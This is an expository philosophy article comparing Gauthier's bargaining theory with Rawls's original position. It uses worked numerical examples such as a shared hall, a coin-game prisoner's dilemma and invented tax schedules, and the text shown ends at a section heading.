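# Bargaining and the Original Position as Methods for Choosing Principles Between Conflicting Interests

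## What the two methods try to do

Bargaining and the original position are methods in moral and political philosophy for choosing common principles when people's interests conflict. Both belong to the social contract tradition, which justifies a principle by showing that the people who live under it would agree to it. In a bargaining theory, the parties know who they are, what they want and what they could get on their own, and each tries to get the best agreement for themselves. In an original-position theory, the parties choose without knowing which person they will turn out to be.

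According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory*, Thomas Hobbes first set out the social contract tradition in full in the seventeenth century. The present forms of the two methods are much more recent. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out what two rational bargainers should expect from a deal, and David Gauthier later built a moral theory on the idea of a rational bargain. The original position comes from *A Theory of Justice*, by the American philosopher John Rawls (1971).

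### Why people need a procedure

Rawls described society as a cooperative venture in which interests both coincide and clash. Everyone lives better by working together than anyone could alone, but each person wants a larger share of the proceeds. Following David Hume, Rawls used the term "circumstances of justice" for conditions in which goods are moderately scarce, no one is strong enough to dominate the rest, and people make conflicting claims on what there is. If goods were so plentiful that cooperation was superfluous, or conditions so harsh that every joint venture broke down, there would be nothing to settle.

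People arguing about what is fair can often agree on a formula, such as that rules should draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and should strike a proper balance between competing claims. Rawls pointed out that they can agree because each of them interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" according to principles he already holds. Those principles also tend to suit the person who holds them. In Rawls's example, a man who knows he is wealthy may find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knows he is poor would most likely propose the opposite. A procedure moves the argument from the division itself to the conditions under which people should choose a principle for dividing. People can disagree about those conditions too, and Rawls accepted that different descriptions of the choice lead to different principles. Still, people who disagree about taxes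 may well agree that nobody should design the tax rules to suit his own finances.

People's interests can conflict even when nobody is selfish, as when two charities compete for the same grant. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a paper in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource. A rough test is whether the parties would swap demands if they swapped places, as the two charities would. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong, however, will oppose a casino whether he stands to own it or live next door to it, so his conflict with the developer is one of values. The distinction affects what each method can do. In *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014) argue that hiding people's identities from them removes disagreement that stems from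 self-interest but leaves deeper disagreement in place. In practice the two kinds of conflict mix, and the sociological paper proposes that a conflict of interest grows more intense when the parties derive their positions from a disagreement about values.

### What a hypothetical agreement shows

Both methods are ways of working out what people would agree to under stated conditions, because nobody ever made the agreements they describe. Older contract theories sometimes appealed to a real agreement, and Hume replied that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent. Consent from the living is no easier to find, since, as Rawls observed, each person finds himself placed at birth in a particular position in a particular society.

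The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is a poor substitute for a real one because it is "no contract at all," and so does not bind people even weakly. Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. Perhaps he would have accepted the proposal before play began, but he did not, and mentioning it only draws attention to the fact that the proposal is fair and sensible. Dworkin also describes a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed to on Monday.

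Most contract theorists now accept that a hypothetical agreement binds no one, and deny that they need it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* sets out their general argument. If idealised choosers would select a rule in a certain setting, real people have a reason to endorse and comply with it, to the extent that they share or could share the choosers' reasons. The agreement is a way of finding out what reasons people have. When Rawls asked why anyone should care about an agreement never entered into, he similarly answered that the conditions built into the original position are ones "that we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept.

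Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, adds that most moral requirements do not come from consent. Few people believe that they must avoid harming others only if they have consented to a principle against it. An argument for a moral principle is therefore no weaker because the hypothetical agreement it uses does not bind people as a promise would. Principles that a state enforces are a harder case because many people think that consent matters there. Stark defends hypothetical agreement in politics only on a particular view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' obligations.

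These replies deal with the poker game better than with the painting. The poker player's imagined agreement points to a reason he can still recognise mid-hand. The owner of the painting would have agreed only because he was ignorant, and he can fairly answer that his ignorance was the problem. So anyone who draws conclusions from a choice made in ignorance has to show that people ought not to use the missing knowledge when they choose principles, as Rawls tries to do. Bargaining theorists do not have that problem, since their parties know everything the real people know, but they have to explain why an agreement that reflects the parties' relative strength should count as moral.

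Philosophers also disagree to some extent about how much the parties' agreement proves. On the strongest reading, a principle is just because the parties would choose it, and there is no further fact for the procedure to get right or wrong. On weaker readings, their choice is evidence that the principle is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both views in Rawls and takes the second to be his considered position.

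### Contractarian and contractualist theories

A contractarian theory derives principles from what self-interested rational parties would agree to, without assuming moral premises. A contractualist theory derives them from an agreement made under conditions designed to be fair or impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the first approach to Hobbes and the second to Kant. According to the encyclopedia's *Contractualism*, contractarian parties try to maximise their own interests in a bargain with others, while contractualist parties pursue their interests in a way that they can justify to other people, who have interests of their own.

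Contractarians and contractualists try to answer different questions. Contractarians want to answer someone who asks why he should be moral at all. If they include a moral premise in the description of the bargain, that person can reject the premise, and it becomes unclear what the agreement adds to the justification. Contractualists start from the conviction that persons are free and equal and ask which principles follow from it. They can reach richer conclusions, but they have little to offer someone who rejects that conviction.

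Theorists disagree about whether to assume that the parties are purely self-interested. Some follow Hume's advice to design institutions as if every person were a knave, even though that is false, because rules that hold among knaves will also hold among better people. Their opponents reply that resolutely self-interested parties cannot count on trust and will settle for second-best arrangements that trusting people would find silly and inefficient. The better assumption depends largely on what the principle is for. Hume's assumption is more useful for a rule between strangers who may cheat one another than for a rule between a choir and a drama club that have shared a building for years.

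Writers use the labels differently. Rawls called his own method contractarian, and Stark uses "contractarianism" for both families. Some writers reserve "contractualism" for the theory of T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles no one could reasonably reject. The parties in his theory know who they are, so a contractualist theory need not hide information from its parties. Although a method is distinct from the purpose it serves, bargaining usually serves contractarian purposes and the original position usually serves contractualist ones.

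### A shared hall

The remaining terms can be defined precisely with an example in which groups A and B must adopt a rule dividing the hours of a shared hall. A's share of the hours is *x*, a number from 0 to 1, and B's share is 1 − *x*. If they cannot agree, the hall stays locked. The example resembles an earlier, well-known one from a lecture Richard Braithwaite gave in Cambridge in 1954, in which Luke and Matthew, two musicians in adjoining flats, had to settle when each could play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics.

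Utility is a number that represents how strongly a party prefers an outcome, including under risk. Nash followed John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in deriving these numbers from preferences between gambles. If a party's preferences are consistent in certain ways, one can assign a number to each outcome so that a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. In the hall example, let A's utility be 2*x* and B's be √(1 − *x*), where *x* is A's share of the hours. A coin toss between all the hours and none is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 to A, the same as half the hours for certain. The toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to B, the same as a quarter of the hours for certain, since √0.25 = 0.5. B would therefore accept fewer hours than the toss gives on average to avoid the risk of getting none, but A would not.

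We cannot tell from these numbers who gains more. Nash noted that if *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Setting the utility of no agreement at zero fixes *b*, but *a* stays arbitrary. Suppose the groups move from an even split to one that gives A 60 per cent of the hours. A's utility rises by 0.2 and B's falls by about 0.075, which looks like a net gain. If we write A's utility as *x*/5 instead of 2*x*, A's preferences have not changed, but A's gain is now 0.02 and the move looks like a net loss. Deciding which description is right requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain in utility is larger or smaller than another's, and choices between gambles do not provide one. Braithwaite proposed a common unit for his two musicians. Patrick Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired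 the attempt but doubted that its geometrical defence would persuade the musicians, and he called such comparisons the *bête noire* of welfare economics.

The feasible outcomes are the pairs of utilities the two groups could reach. To get utility *u*<sub>A</sub>, A needs a share *u*<sub>A</sub>/2 of the hours, and to get *u*<sub>B</sub>, B needs a share *u*<sub>B</sub>². The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so a pair of non-negative utilities is feasible when *u*<sub>A</sub>/2 + *u*<sub>B</sub>² ≤ 1. The fallback point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here 0 for both. In Hobbes's theory, the fallback point is the state of nature, a life without government or enforceable rules.

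An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A locked hall fails this condition, because any division that gives both groups some hours is better for both. A rule that leaves some hours unused fails it as well. So does tossing a coin for the whole hall, which is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B, when an even split is worth 1 to A and about 0.71 to B. Once the groups allocate every hour, though, the condition has no more to offer:

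| A's share *x* | A's utility, 2*x* | B's utility, √(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

A's utility, 2*x*, rises with *x*, while B's, √(1 − *x*), falls. Any change in *x* therefore makes one group better off and the other worse off, so every division from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 is Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one group takes the whole hall. Efficiency rules out wasting hours but doesn't determine how A and B should divide them.

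### Three questions to ask of any method

Efficiency alone does not settle which principles to choose, and the two methods differ in what they add to it. Rawls remarked that a problem of rational choice has a definite answer only if we know the parties' beliefs and interests, their relations to one another, the alternatives they face and how the parties decide. Three questions cover most of these points when comparing bargaining with the original position.

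Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows both his own tastes and preferences and the other's. A veil of ignorance hides from choosers who they are and what they stand to gain. Someone choosing a rule for the hall behind such a veil might know both utility functions but not which was his. Rawls hid more, including people's conceptions of a good life.

If the two groups fail to agree, the hall stays locked and each gets its fallback of 0, so neither would do worse under any division. If A could use a barn worth 1 to it, however, A would refuse any rule with 2*x* below 1. The groups could then agree only on divisions that give A at least half the hours, even though the hall and their wishes for it had not changed. People in the original position also have a fallback, which in Rawls's version is a general egoism in which everyone pursues his own ends. None of them can use it as a threat,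 because none knows how well he would do in it.

Both methods need a rule that turns the parties' reasons into a choice. In a bargain, A still wants *x* = 1 and B still wants *x* = 0 even when both know all the facts. Theorists therefore need a bargaining solution, a rule that picks an agreement based on the possible outcomes and the fallback point. They have proposed several, which can differ significantly. In the original position, the parties don't know what distinguishes them from each other, so they all reason alike and one chooser's decision can stand for everyone's. That chooser needs a rule for deciding without knowing whether he will be A or B.

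## Gauthier: principles as the outcome of a rational bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to derive moral principles from a bargain. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to defend a traditional view of morality as a rational, impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests, using only the theory of rational choice. Economists usually take a rational person to be someone who maximises her own utility, so it is puzzling why she would have a reason to accept such a constraint. Gauthier answers that when people each maximise directly, they often end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. They can do better by agreeing to hold back, and he thinks the terms rational people would agree to are principles of justice.

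### Starting without a moral premise

In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, an early statement of the theory, Gauthier (1979) imagines being offered a choice of pieces of cake and greedily taking the largest. When another person complains that this isn't fair, he agrees, because he was trying to get the largest piece, not to be fair. A moralist might answer that deep down he prefers to consider other people. Gauthier rejects this because it redefines his preferences until they match morality. The moralist might instead say that reason requires him to give everyone's preferences the same weight as his own. Gauthier rejects this too, because he finds a moral assumption, often a hidden one, in every defence of the idea. He assumes only that a person acts rationally in so far as he tries to maximise his expected utility, where utility measures his own preferences.

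Those preferences need not be selfish. In his Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) assumes only that one person's preferences have no necessary link with another's. Two charities competing for a grant satisfy that assumption.

People like this can sometimes manage without morality. In a perfectly competitive market, each buyer and seller takes prices as given and does the best he can, and the result is Pareto-optimal. But most of life is not a perfect market. In one of Gauthier's examples, several factories each release their waste into the air because that is the cheapest way to get rid of it. The pollution may cost the factories more in total than they save, yet none would gain by stopping alone.

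Gauthier also gives a numerical example, adapted from the political theorist Russell Hardin. Each of ten people can pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of the ten. If they all pay, each receives $10 of benefit for $5 and so gains $5. But suppose that *n* of the others pay. Someone who also pays gains *n* + 1 − 5, or *n* − 4 dollars, while someone who doesn't pay gains *n* dollars. Refusing is $4 better whatever the others do, so nobody pays and everyone gets nothing.

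An agreement would help in both cases, but it raises two problems. The factories could agree to use a cleaner method, but some suffer little from the smoke or would find it expensive to change, so the others would have to compensate them. Many payment schedules would leave every factory better off, so they need a reason to choose one. Even after they agree, each factory would still prefer to keep polluting while the others stop. Gauthier's bargaining rule addresses the first problem, and his account of compliance addresses the second.

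### The bargain in the shared hall

The bargain begins from an initial position, which is what each party brings to the table. In the hall example this is the fallback point, a utility of 0 for each group. (Gauthier excludes from it whatever a party gained by making the others worse off.)

Each party then claims as much as it could get without pushing anyone else below the initial position. Groups A and B both claim every hour in the hall, which would give A a utility of 2 or B a utility of 1. The claims cannot both be met, so at least one group must concede something.

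To know who is conceding more, the groups need a way to compare concessions. They can't compare losses of utility directly, because each group's unit is arbitrary. As *Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010), a commentary on the book's bargaining chapter, explains, Gauthier avoids the problem by measuring each concession as a fraction of what the party stood to gain:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − initial position)

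A party's relative concession is 0 if it gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gets no more than its initial position. If A's share of the hours is *x*, A's relative concession is (2 − 2*x*)/2 = 1 − *x*, and B's is 1 − √(1 − *x*). The unit of utility cancels, so if we write A's utility as *x*/5 instead of 2*x*, A's claim becomes 1/5, but its relative concession, (1/5 − *x*/5)/(1/5), is still 1 − *x*.

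Minimax relative concession is the rule of choosing the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. The table gives the concessions for several divisions of the hall:

| A's share *x* | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.618 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
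| 0.75 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

As *x* rises, A concedes less and B concedes more, so the larger concession is smallest where the two are equal. That happens when 1 − *x* = 1 − √(1 − *x*), or *x* = √(1 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is *x* = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. A gets about 62 per cent of the hours and B about 38 per cent, and each concedes about 38 per cent of its claim.

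B gets fewer hours because the first few are worth so much to it. With 38 per cent of the hours, B gets 62 per cent of the utility it would get from all of them, while A needs 62 per cent of the hours to reach the same proportion of its own maximum. B's utilities are derived from its choices between gambles, so B in effect loses hours because it is cautious about risk. Anyone who thinks the groups should have equal time will find this odd, but Gauthier's rule equalises the proportion of the possible utility gain that each group receives, and hours matter only as a means to utility.

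A's initial position affects the result both directly and by limiting what B can claim. If A has the barn worth 1 to fall back on, A starts at 1 while B still starts at 0. A still claims 2, but B can now claim only half of the hours, worth about 0.71 to B, because A needs the other half to do as well as with the barn. A's relative concession becomes 2 − 2*x* and B's becomes 1 − √(2(1 − *x*)), which are equal at *x* ≈ 0.81. A's share of the hours therefore rises from 62 to 81 per cent, although A never uses the barn.

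The rule normally leads to equal concessions between two parties, but equality can be wasteful when there are more. Suppose a third group, C, must also agree before the hall can open, and wants only to store chairs in a cellar that A and B have no use for. If everyone had to concede equally, C would give up 38 per cent of its claim and nobody would gain. Minimax relative concession limits only the largest concession, so A and B still concede 38 per cent each, and C can have the whole cellar.

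### Why everyone would accept the rule

In the 1979 paper, Gauthier argues for the rule from the fact that any agreement requires someone to concede at least the minimax amount. In the hall example, no division lets both groups concede less than 38 per cent. Suppose A decides that conceding that much would be irrational. What is rational for A is rational for B too, so B must also refuse, and the hall stays locked. But both groups gain from an agreement, so it must be rational to concede 38 per cent. It can't be rational to concede more, because an agreement is available in which nobody has to. Every party can reason this way, so all of them accept the minimax concession and no more.

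The argument depends on how the parties measure concessions. If A and B measured them in hours given up, the same steps would lead to an even split, which minimizes the larger loss of hours. Gauthier has a good reason to use utility instead, because the groups want hours only for what they can do with them. His ratio also avoids interpersonal comparisons, but so does Nash's solution, which gives A two-thirds of the hours. Gauthier therefore needs a further reason to prefer his measure to its rivals.

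Gauthier then argues that the rational bargain is also the fair one. It would be unfair to deprive someone of a benefit when nobody else gains from it, so a fair agreement has to be Pareto-optimal. It would also be unfair to profit at another person's expense. To say what that means in a bargain, he looks at the proportion of the possible gain that each party receives:

relative benefit = (outcome − initial position) / (claim − initial position)

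One party profits at another's expense if it can get its benefit only because the other accepts a smaller relative benefit than anyone needs to accept. A fair agreement therefore makes the smallest relative benefit as large as possible, a principle Gauthier calls maximin relative benefit in the book. Because a party's relative benefit and relative concession always add up to 1, this principle picks the same outcome as making the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the hall example, each group receives about 62 per cent of its possible gain. An even split of the hours would give A only 50 per cent and B 71 per cent, so by this standard B would be profiting at A's expense.

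Gauthier says that we can assess an existing form of cooperation as if it were the outcome of a bargain, even if nobody actually bargained. He also treats the minimax rule as the object of a single hypothetical agreement among everyone who might need to cooperate. A theory about dividing hours or cleaning costs thus becomes a theory about choosing principles, because people agree on the rule for all such bargains.

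It is also why he thinks his parties don't need a veil of ignorance. He argues that equally rational people who need one rule for every bargain must all choose the same rule, so none of them, not even Rawls's wealthy man, can tailor it to himself. They can still enter a bargain with very different resources, as A's barn illustrates, and he acknowledges that this is the real worry about his theory.

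In the 1983 lecture, Gauthier argues further that Rawls built his theory on the wrong kind of choice. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely Brian is to be needed. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, each has to anticipate a choice that depends on what the other anticipates. Since one chooser can stand for everyone behind a veil of ignorance, the choice there is like Jane's first problem. Gauthier thinks morality exists to deal with problems like her second, in which people know who they are and have to adjust to each other.

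Critics have doubted that the bargain produces impartiality. Harman (1988), in *Rationality in Agreement*, calls the title *Morals by Agreement* potentially misleading because, on Harman's reading, certain basic principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, makes a related objection to the bargainers' rationality, arguing that Gauthier gives the "fully rational" parties equal bargaining power from the start by assuming that they pursue mutual advantage. The hall example gives this some support. A group that could convince the other that it would rather see the hall locked than concede 38 per cent might well get more than the rule allows. Gauthier rules that out by assuming that the other group would be just as stubborn, which is plausible for ideally rational bargainers but not for most real ones.

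### Why keep the agreement?

Hobbes thought people would not keep their agreements without a sovereign to enforce them. Hume described a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules because honesty usually benefits him, but breaks them whenever he can profit safely. Hume admitted he had no answer likely to convince such a man. Gauthier once believed that no answer was possible, and wrote in 1967 that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By 1979 he had changed his mind, and argued that it is rational to keep bargains because it is advantageous to be able to expect people to keep them. But the knave can accept that everyone benefits from being able to rely on others and still do better by cheating when nobody will notice.

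Gauthier tries to close the gap in the 1983 lecture. He uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Each player shows heads or tails, and they win or lose money as follows:

| | Other player shows heads | Other player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| You show heads | $2 each | You lose $3, the other wins $3 |
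| You show tails | You win $3, the other loses $3 | $1 each |

Heads is the cooperative choice. If the other player shows heads, you get $3 from tails and $2 from heads. If the other player shows tails, you get $1 from tails and lose $3 from heads. Tails is better either way, so two players who each maximise their winnings get $1 each, when they could have had $2 each by both choosing heads.

Gauthier warns against concluding too quickly that maximisers defeat their own purposes. The two players would do better if both changed their choice, but neither can do better by changing alone. A player who shows tails can say that he made the best choice available to him and that the other player's choice cost him the extra dollar. To convince him, Gauthier has to show that the player himself would do better as a different sort of person.

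Gauthier asks which disposition would benefit a person most. A straightforward maximiser always makes the choice with the best expected result for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. Suppose people can tell which kind they are dealing with. Two constrained maximisers both show heads and get $2 each. A straightforward maximiser gets only $1 whoever she meets, because they know what she will do. Someone choosing a disposition purely for her own advantage would therefore become a constrained maximiser. When she then meets another constrained maximiser, she shows heads and takes $2, even though she could win $3 by showing tails. Gauthier's argument doesn't rely on her reputation, and he says it holds even for someone who will face such a choice only once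 in her life.

The most common reply is that it would be even better to seem like a constrained maximiser without being one. Gauthier grants that pretence may sometimes be the rational policy but denies that anyone has shown it always must be. People who want to cooperate have good reason to get better at recognising each other and spotting cheats. Koons (1994) explains that Gauthier's argument requires people to be at least "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of telling what type of decision-maker another person is.

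We can use his dollar figures to estimate how good that chance has to be. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 90 per cent of the time and otherwise both show tails. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained maximiser 10 per cent of the time. The constrained maximiser then expects 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $1 = $1.90 from her own kind and 0.1 × (−$3) + 0.9 × $1 = $0.60 from the others, an average of $1.25. The straightforward maximiser expects 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.20 from constrained maximisers and $1 from her own kind, an average of $1.10. Constrained maximisers therefore do better, but only by 15 cents. If straightforward maximisers fool them 20 per cent of the time instead, the averages become $1.05 for constrained maximisers and $1.20 for straightforward ones, so straightforward maximisers do better.

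More generally, let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, *q* the chance that a cheat fools one of them, and *r* the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. With these payoffs, constrained maximisers do better on average when

*p*/*q* > 2 + 4(1 − *r*)/*r*

When half the population are constrained maximisers, they need to recognise each other at more than six times the rate at which cheats fool them. When only a tenth are, they need to do so at more than 38 times that rate. Gauthier accepts that the actual advantage of being a cooperator depends on such facts. His argument may well hold in a community where most people are honest and know each other fairly well, but it gives a few honest people among skilled liars little reason to stay honest. Liars also have as much reason to improve their skills as the people trying to detect them.

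Gauthier's argument faces a further difficulty even if nobody can pretend. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of what one gains by having it, and the second is that once one has it, it is rational to act on it. The second step doesn't obviously follow from the first. A rich eccentric might pay someone a fortune to take a drug that makes her give away her shoes the next morning. Taking the drug could be rational without making it rational to give away the shoes. Likewise, a constrained maximiser who is about to show heads in the coin game already has the other player's trust, and she would gain a dollar by showing tails. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), readers have received no part of Gauthier's programme more sceptically than the idea that instrumentally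 rational people would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices. The eccentric's offer is not a perfect parallel, since Gauthier's cooperator benefits because others foresee how she will act, while the eccentric pays only for taking the drug. That difference makes Gauthier's position easier to defend, but he still has to explain why the reasons for acquiring a disposition should settle what to do when one would gain more by acting against it.

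### From maximising to optimising

Gauthier changed the theory considerably after 1986. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he stopped defending the book's original theory in 1993 but kept the idea of a contractarian morality. In the 1990s he came to think the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and turned to assurance games, in which each player does best to cooperate as long as the other does. Neither player gains by cheating a cooperator in such a game, so the main problem is whether they can trust each other's plans.

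Gauthier published his most explicit revision in "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 article in *Ethics* that looked back at the book. He replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto-optimisation. The constrained maximiser of 1986 still maximised indirectly, since she accepted constraints because the disposition to accept them had the best expected results for her. By 2013 Gauthier no longer thought that the rationality of cooperating had to come from maximising at all. A companion article, *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier 2013), argues that rational people who interact should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome rather than each look for the best reply to the others. In the coin game, showing heads is then the rational choice in its own right, provided that the other player can be expected to do the same.

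Hurley, reviewing the 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays *Rational Deliberation*, describes the change as a conversion. Gauthier came to reject what he called the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing", and held that an interaction is not fully rational if some people could have gained more without making others worse off. He therefore no longer needed the awkward step from a rational disposition to a rational act. But the new position also gives the sensible knave an easier reply. Gauthier argues, as Hurley quotes him, that both players would do better if they let optimality guide them, yet in 1983 he had insisted that showing what would be better for both players was not enough to convince either of them. The knave can accept that a pair of optimisers does better than a pair of maximisers and still ask why he should be an optimiser when he could win $3.

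Optimality alone still doesn't determine how to divide the hall, so Gauthier kept his principle of distribution under a new name, maximin proportionate gain. It again maximizes the smallest proportion of possible gain that any party receives, so the hall would still go 62 per cent to A and 38 per cent to B. But he was less insistent on the exact formula. According to Hurley, he argued that any acceptable alternative must produce a relatively efficient and relatively fair outcome, and he thought that most societies achieve neither because an elite group of men takes most of the benefits.

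In the later essays, Gauthier also gives a different answer to the person who would rather pretend. He compares morality with friendship. A true friend treats certain considerations, such as her friend's need for help, as reasons to act, without first working out what she will gain. Someone who acts only for his own benefit can't be a true friend, so he misses the benefits of having friends. Gauthier thinks the same is true of keeping promises and dealing fairly. In these essays, self-interest is only one of several sources of reasons, a large change from the single premise of 1979. But he still thinks self-interest gives even the man with the largest piece of cake a reason to want to be someone who cares about other things.

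## Rawls: principles chosen without knowing one's own position

Gauthier's bargainers know what they own and what they could do without one another, and this influences their agreement. Rawls wanted to keep the idea of an agreement but remove that influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates the problem with John Locke's social contract, in which the parties are free and equal but know their sex, wealth and talents. Locke assumed that most of them could rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of government, so he could regard a state as legitimate even if only men of property could vote. Rawls's remedy was the original position, a hypothetical situation in which parties choose principles of justice under fair conditions, above all without knowing who they are.

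The parties choose principles for what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social institutions. He begins there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone could have earned a better start.

### The parties and the veil

The parties are rational in the economist's narrow sense of taking effective means to their ends. They are also mutually disinterested, so each tries to do well for himself and is indifferent to how the others do. Rawls does not mean that they are selfish, since a person's ends may include his family or his church, and two saints with opposed ideals can conflict as much as two merchants. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the parties to trustees, who fail in their duty if they sacrifice their own beneficiaries to help someone else's. Rawls also assumes that they feel no envy, since an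 envious party might refuse a gain for himself to stop another person gaining more.

Behind the veil of ignorance, no party knows his class, his talents, his conception of a good life or his own psychology, including whether he likes taking risks. The parties also don't know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, politics and human psychology, and that the circumstances of justice hold in their society. They can therefore reject a principle because, for example, people who grew up under it would never come to support it.

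The parties don't know what they want, so Rawls gives them a basis for choosing by listing primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's plan of life. These are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Each party tries to get as much of them as he can, and the parties compare people's positions by their shares of these goods, not by utility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, philosophers objected by describing plans of life for which one or another of the goods is useless. Rawls later redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. Under this definition, a monk who wants no income is not a counterexample, but the list depends on a moral view of what a citizen is.

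Rawls has the parties choose from a short list of principles instead of inventing their own. The list includes maximising total or average utility, promoting human excellence, Rawls's own two principles, and several mixtures. The parties compare the candidates in pairs and must agree unanimously on the best one. Rawls admits that relying on a list is unsatisfactory, because it might omit a better conception of justice.

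Every candidate principle must meet some formal conditions. It must be general, so it names nobody, and it must apply to everyone. It must also rank conflicting claims, which excludes a rule letting everyone pursue their own aims as they please. Two other conditions, publicity and finality, matter more for the argument. Publicity means that everyone will know which principles govern their society. Finality means that there is no higher standard to appeal to, and the parties know they cannot choose again later.

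### Why nobody can bargain

In Gauthier's bargain, A got more hours of the hall because it had a barn. Behind Rawls's veil, a person doesn't know whether he owns the barn or has to deal with its owner. Rawls imagines a party who threatens to hold out unless the others accept principles that favour him. The threat is useless because he doesn't know which principles those are. Members of a coalition couldn't write a rule in their own favour either, because they couldn't describe themselves well enough. Rawls wanted this result because he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all.

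Parties who don't know their own positions all reason alike, so they easily reach unanimous agreement. Rawls thought that with full information they could agree unanimously only on a few obvious cases.

Rawls found one exception, which concerns saving for later generations. The parties know they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. They could therefore agree to save nothing for their successors, since their decision can't change what earlier generations saved for them. To prevent this, Rawls suggests treating the parties as heads of families who care about their descendants, or requiring them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

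Gauthier and the philosopher Jean Hampton both objected that if one person's reasoning can stand for everyone's, the parties don't make an agreement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that not every contract is an exchange of advantages. People who marry, like the settlers who signed the Mayflower Compact, commit themselves to shared terms on condition that the others do too. That is true, but the commitment must also affect what the parties choose. Rawls tries to show that it does with his argument about the strains of commitment.

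### The two principles

*Equality & Justification*, by Munoz-Dardé, gives Rawls's later wording of the principles he thinks the parties would choose. The first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle.

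The basic liberties include the right to vote, freedom of speech and conscience, the right to hold personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest, but not a right to own factories or complete freedom of contract. These liberties take strict priority over the second principle, and within that principle fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. A government may not take political rights from some citizens in return for higher wages, even if those citizens would accept the trade. It may limit a basic liberty only to protect other basic liberties or, in a society that cannot yet establish them all, to create the conditions for doing so.

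Rawls argues informally for these principles. No party can reasonably expect more than an equal share of primary goods, and none has a reason to accept less, so they start from equality. But higher pay may persuade people to train for years or take on difficult jobs, which can leave everyone with more. Parties who feel no envy have no reason to refuse inequalities that benefit everyone in this way. Because the parties start from equality, those who gain least have something like a veto.

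Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose between four tax systems, all of which respect the basic liberties and fair opportunity. The incomes below are invented, in thousands of dollars:

| Tax on higher earnings | Less advantaged group | More advantaged group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enough to equalise incomes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Moderate | 18 | 40 | 29 |
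| Low | 12 | 50 | 31 |

The difference principle selects the high tax, because the less advantaged group gets 20 under it, more than under any other system. If we treat income as a measure of utility, the principle of average utility selects the low tax. A society that maximised the average while guaranteeing everyone at least 15 would choose the moderate tax.

### The argument from maximin

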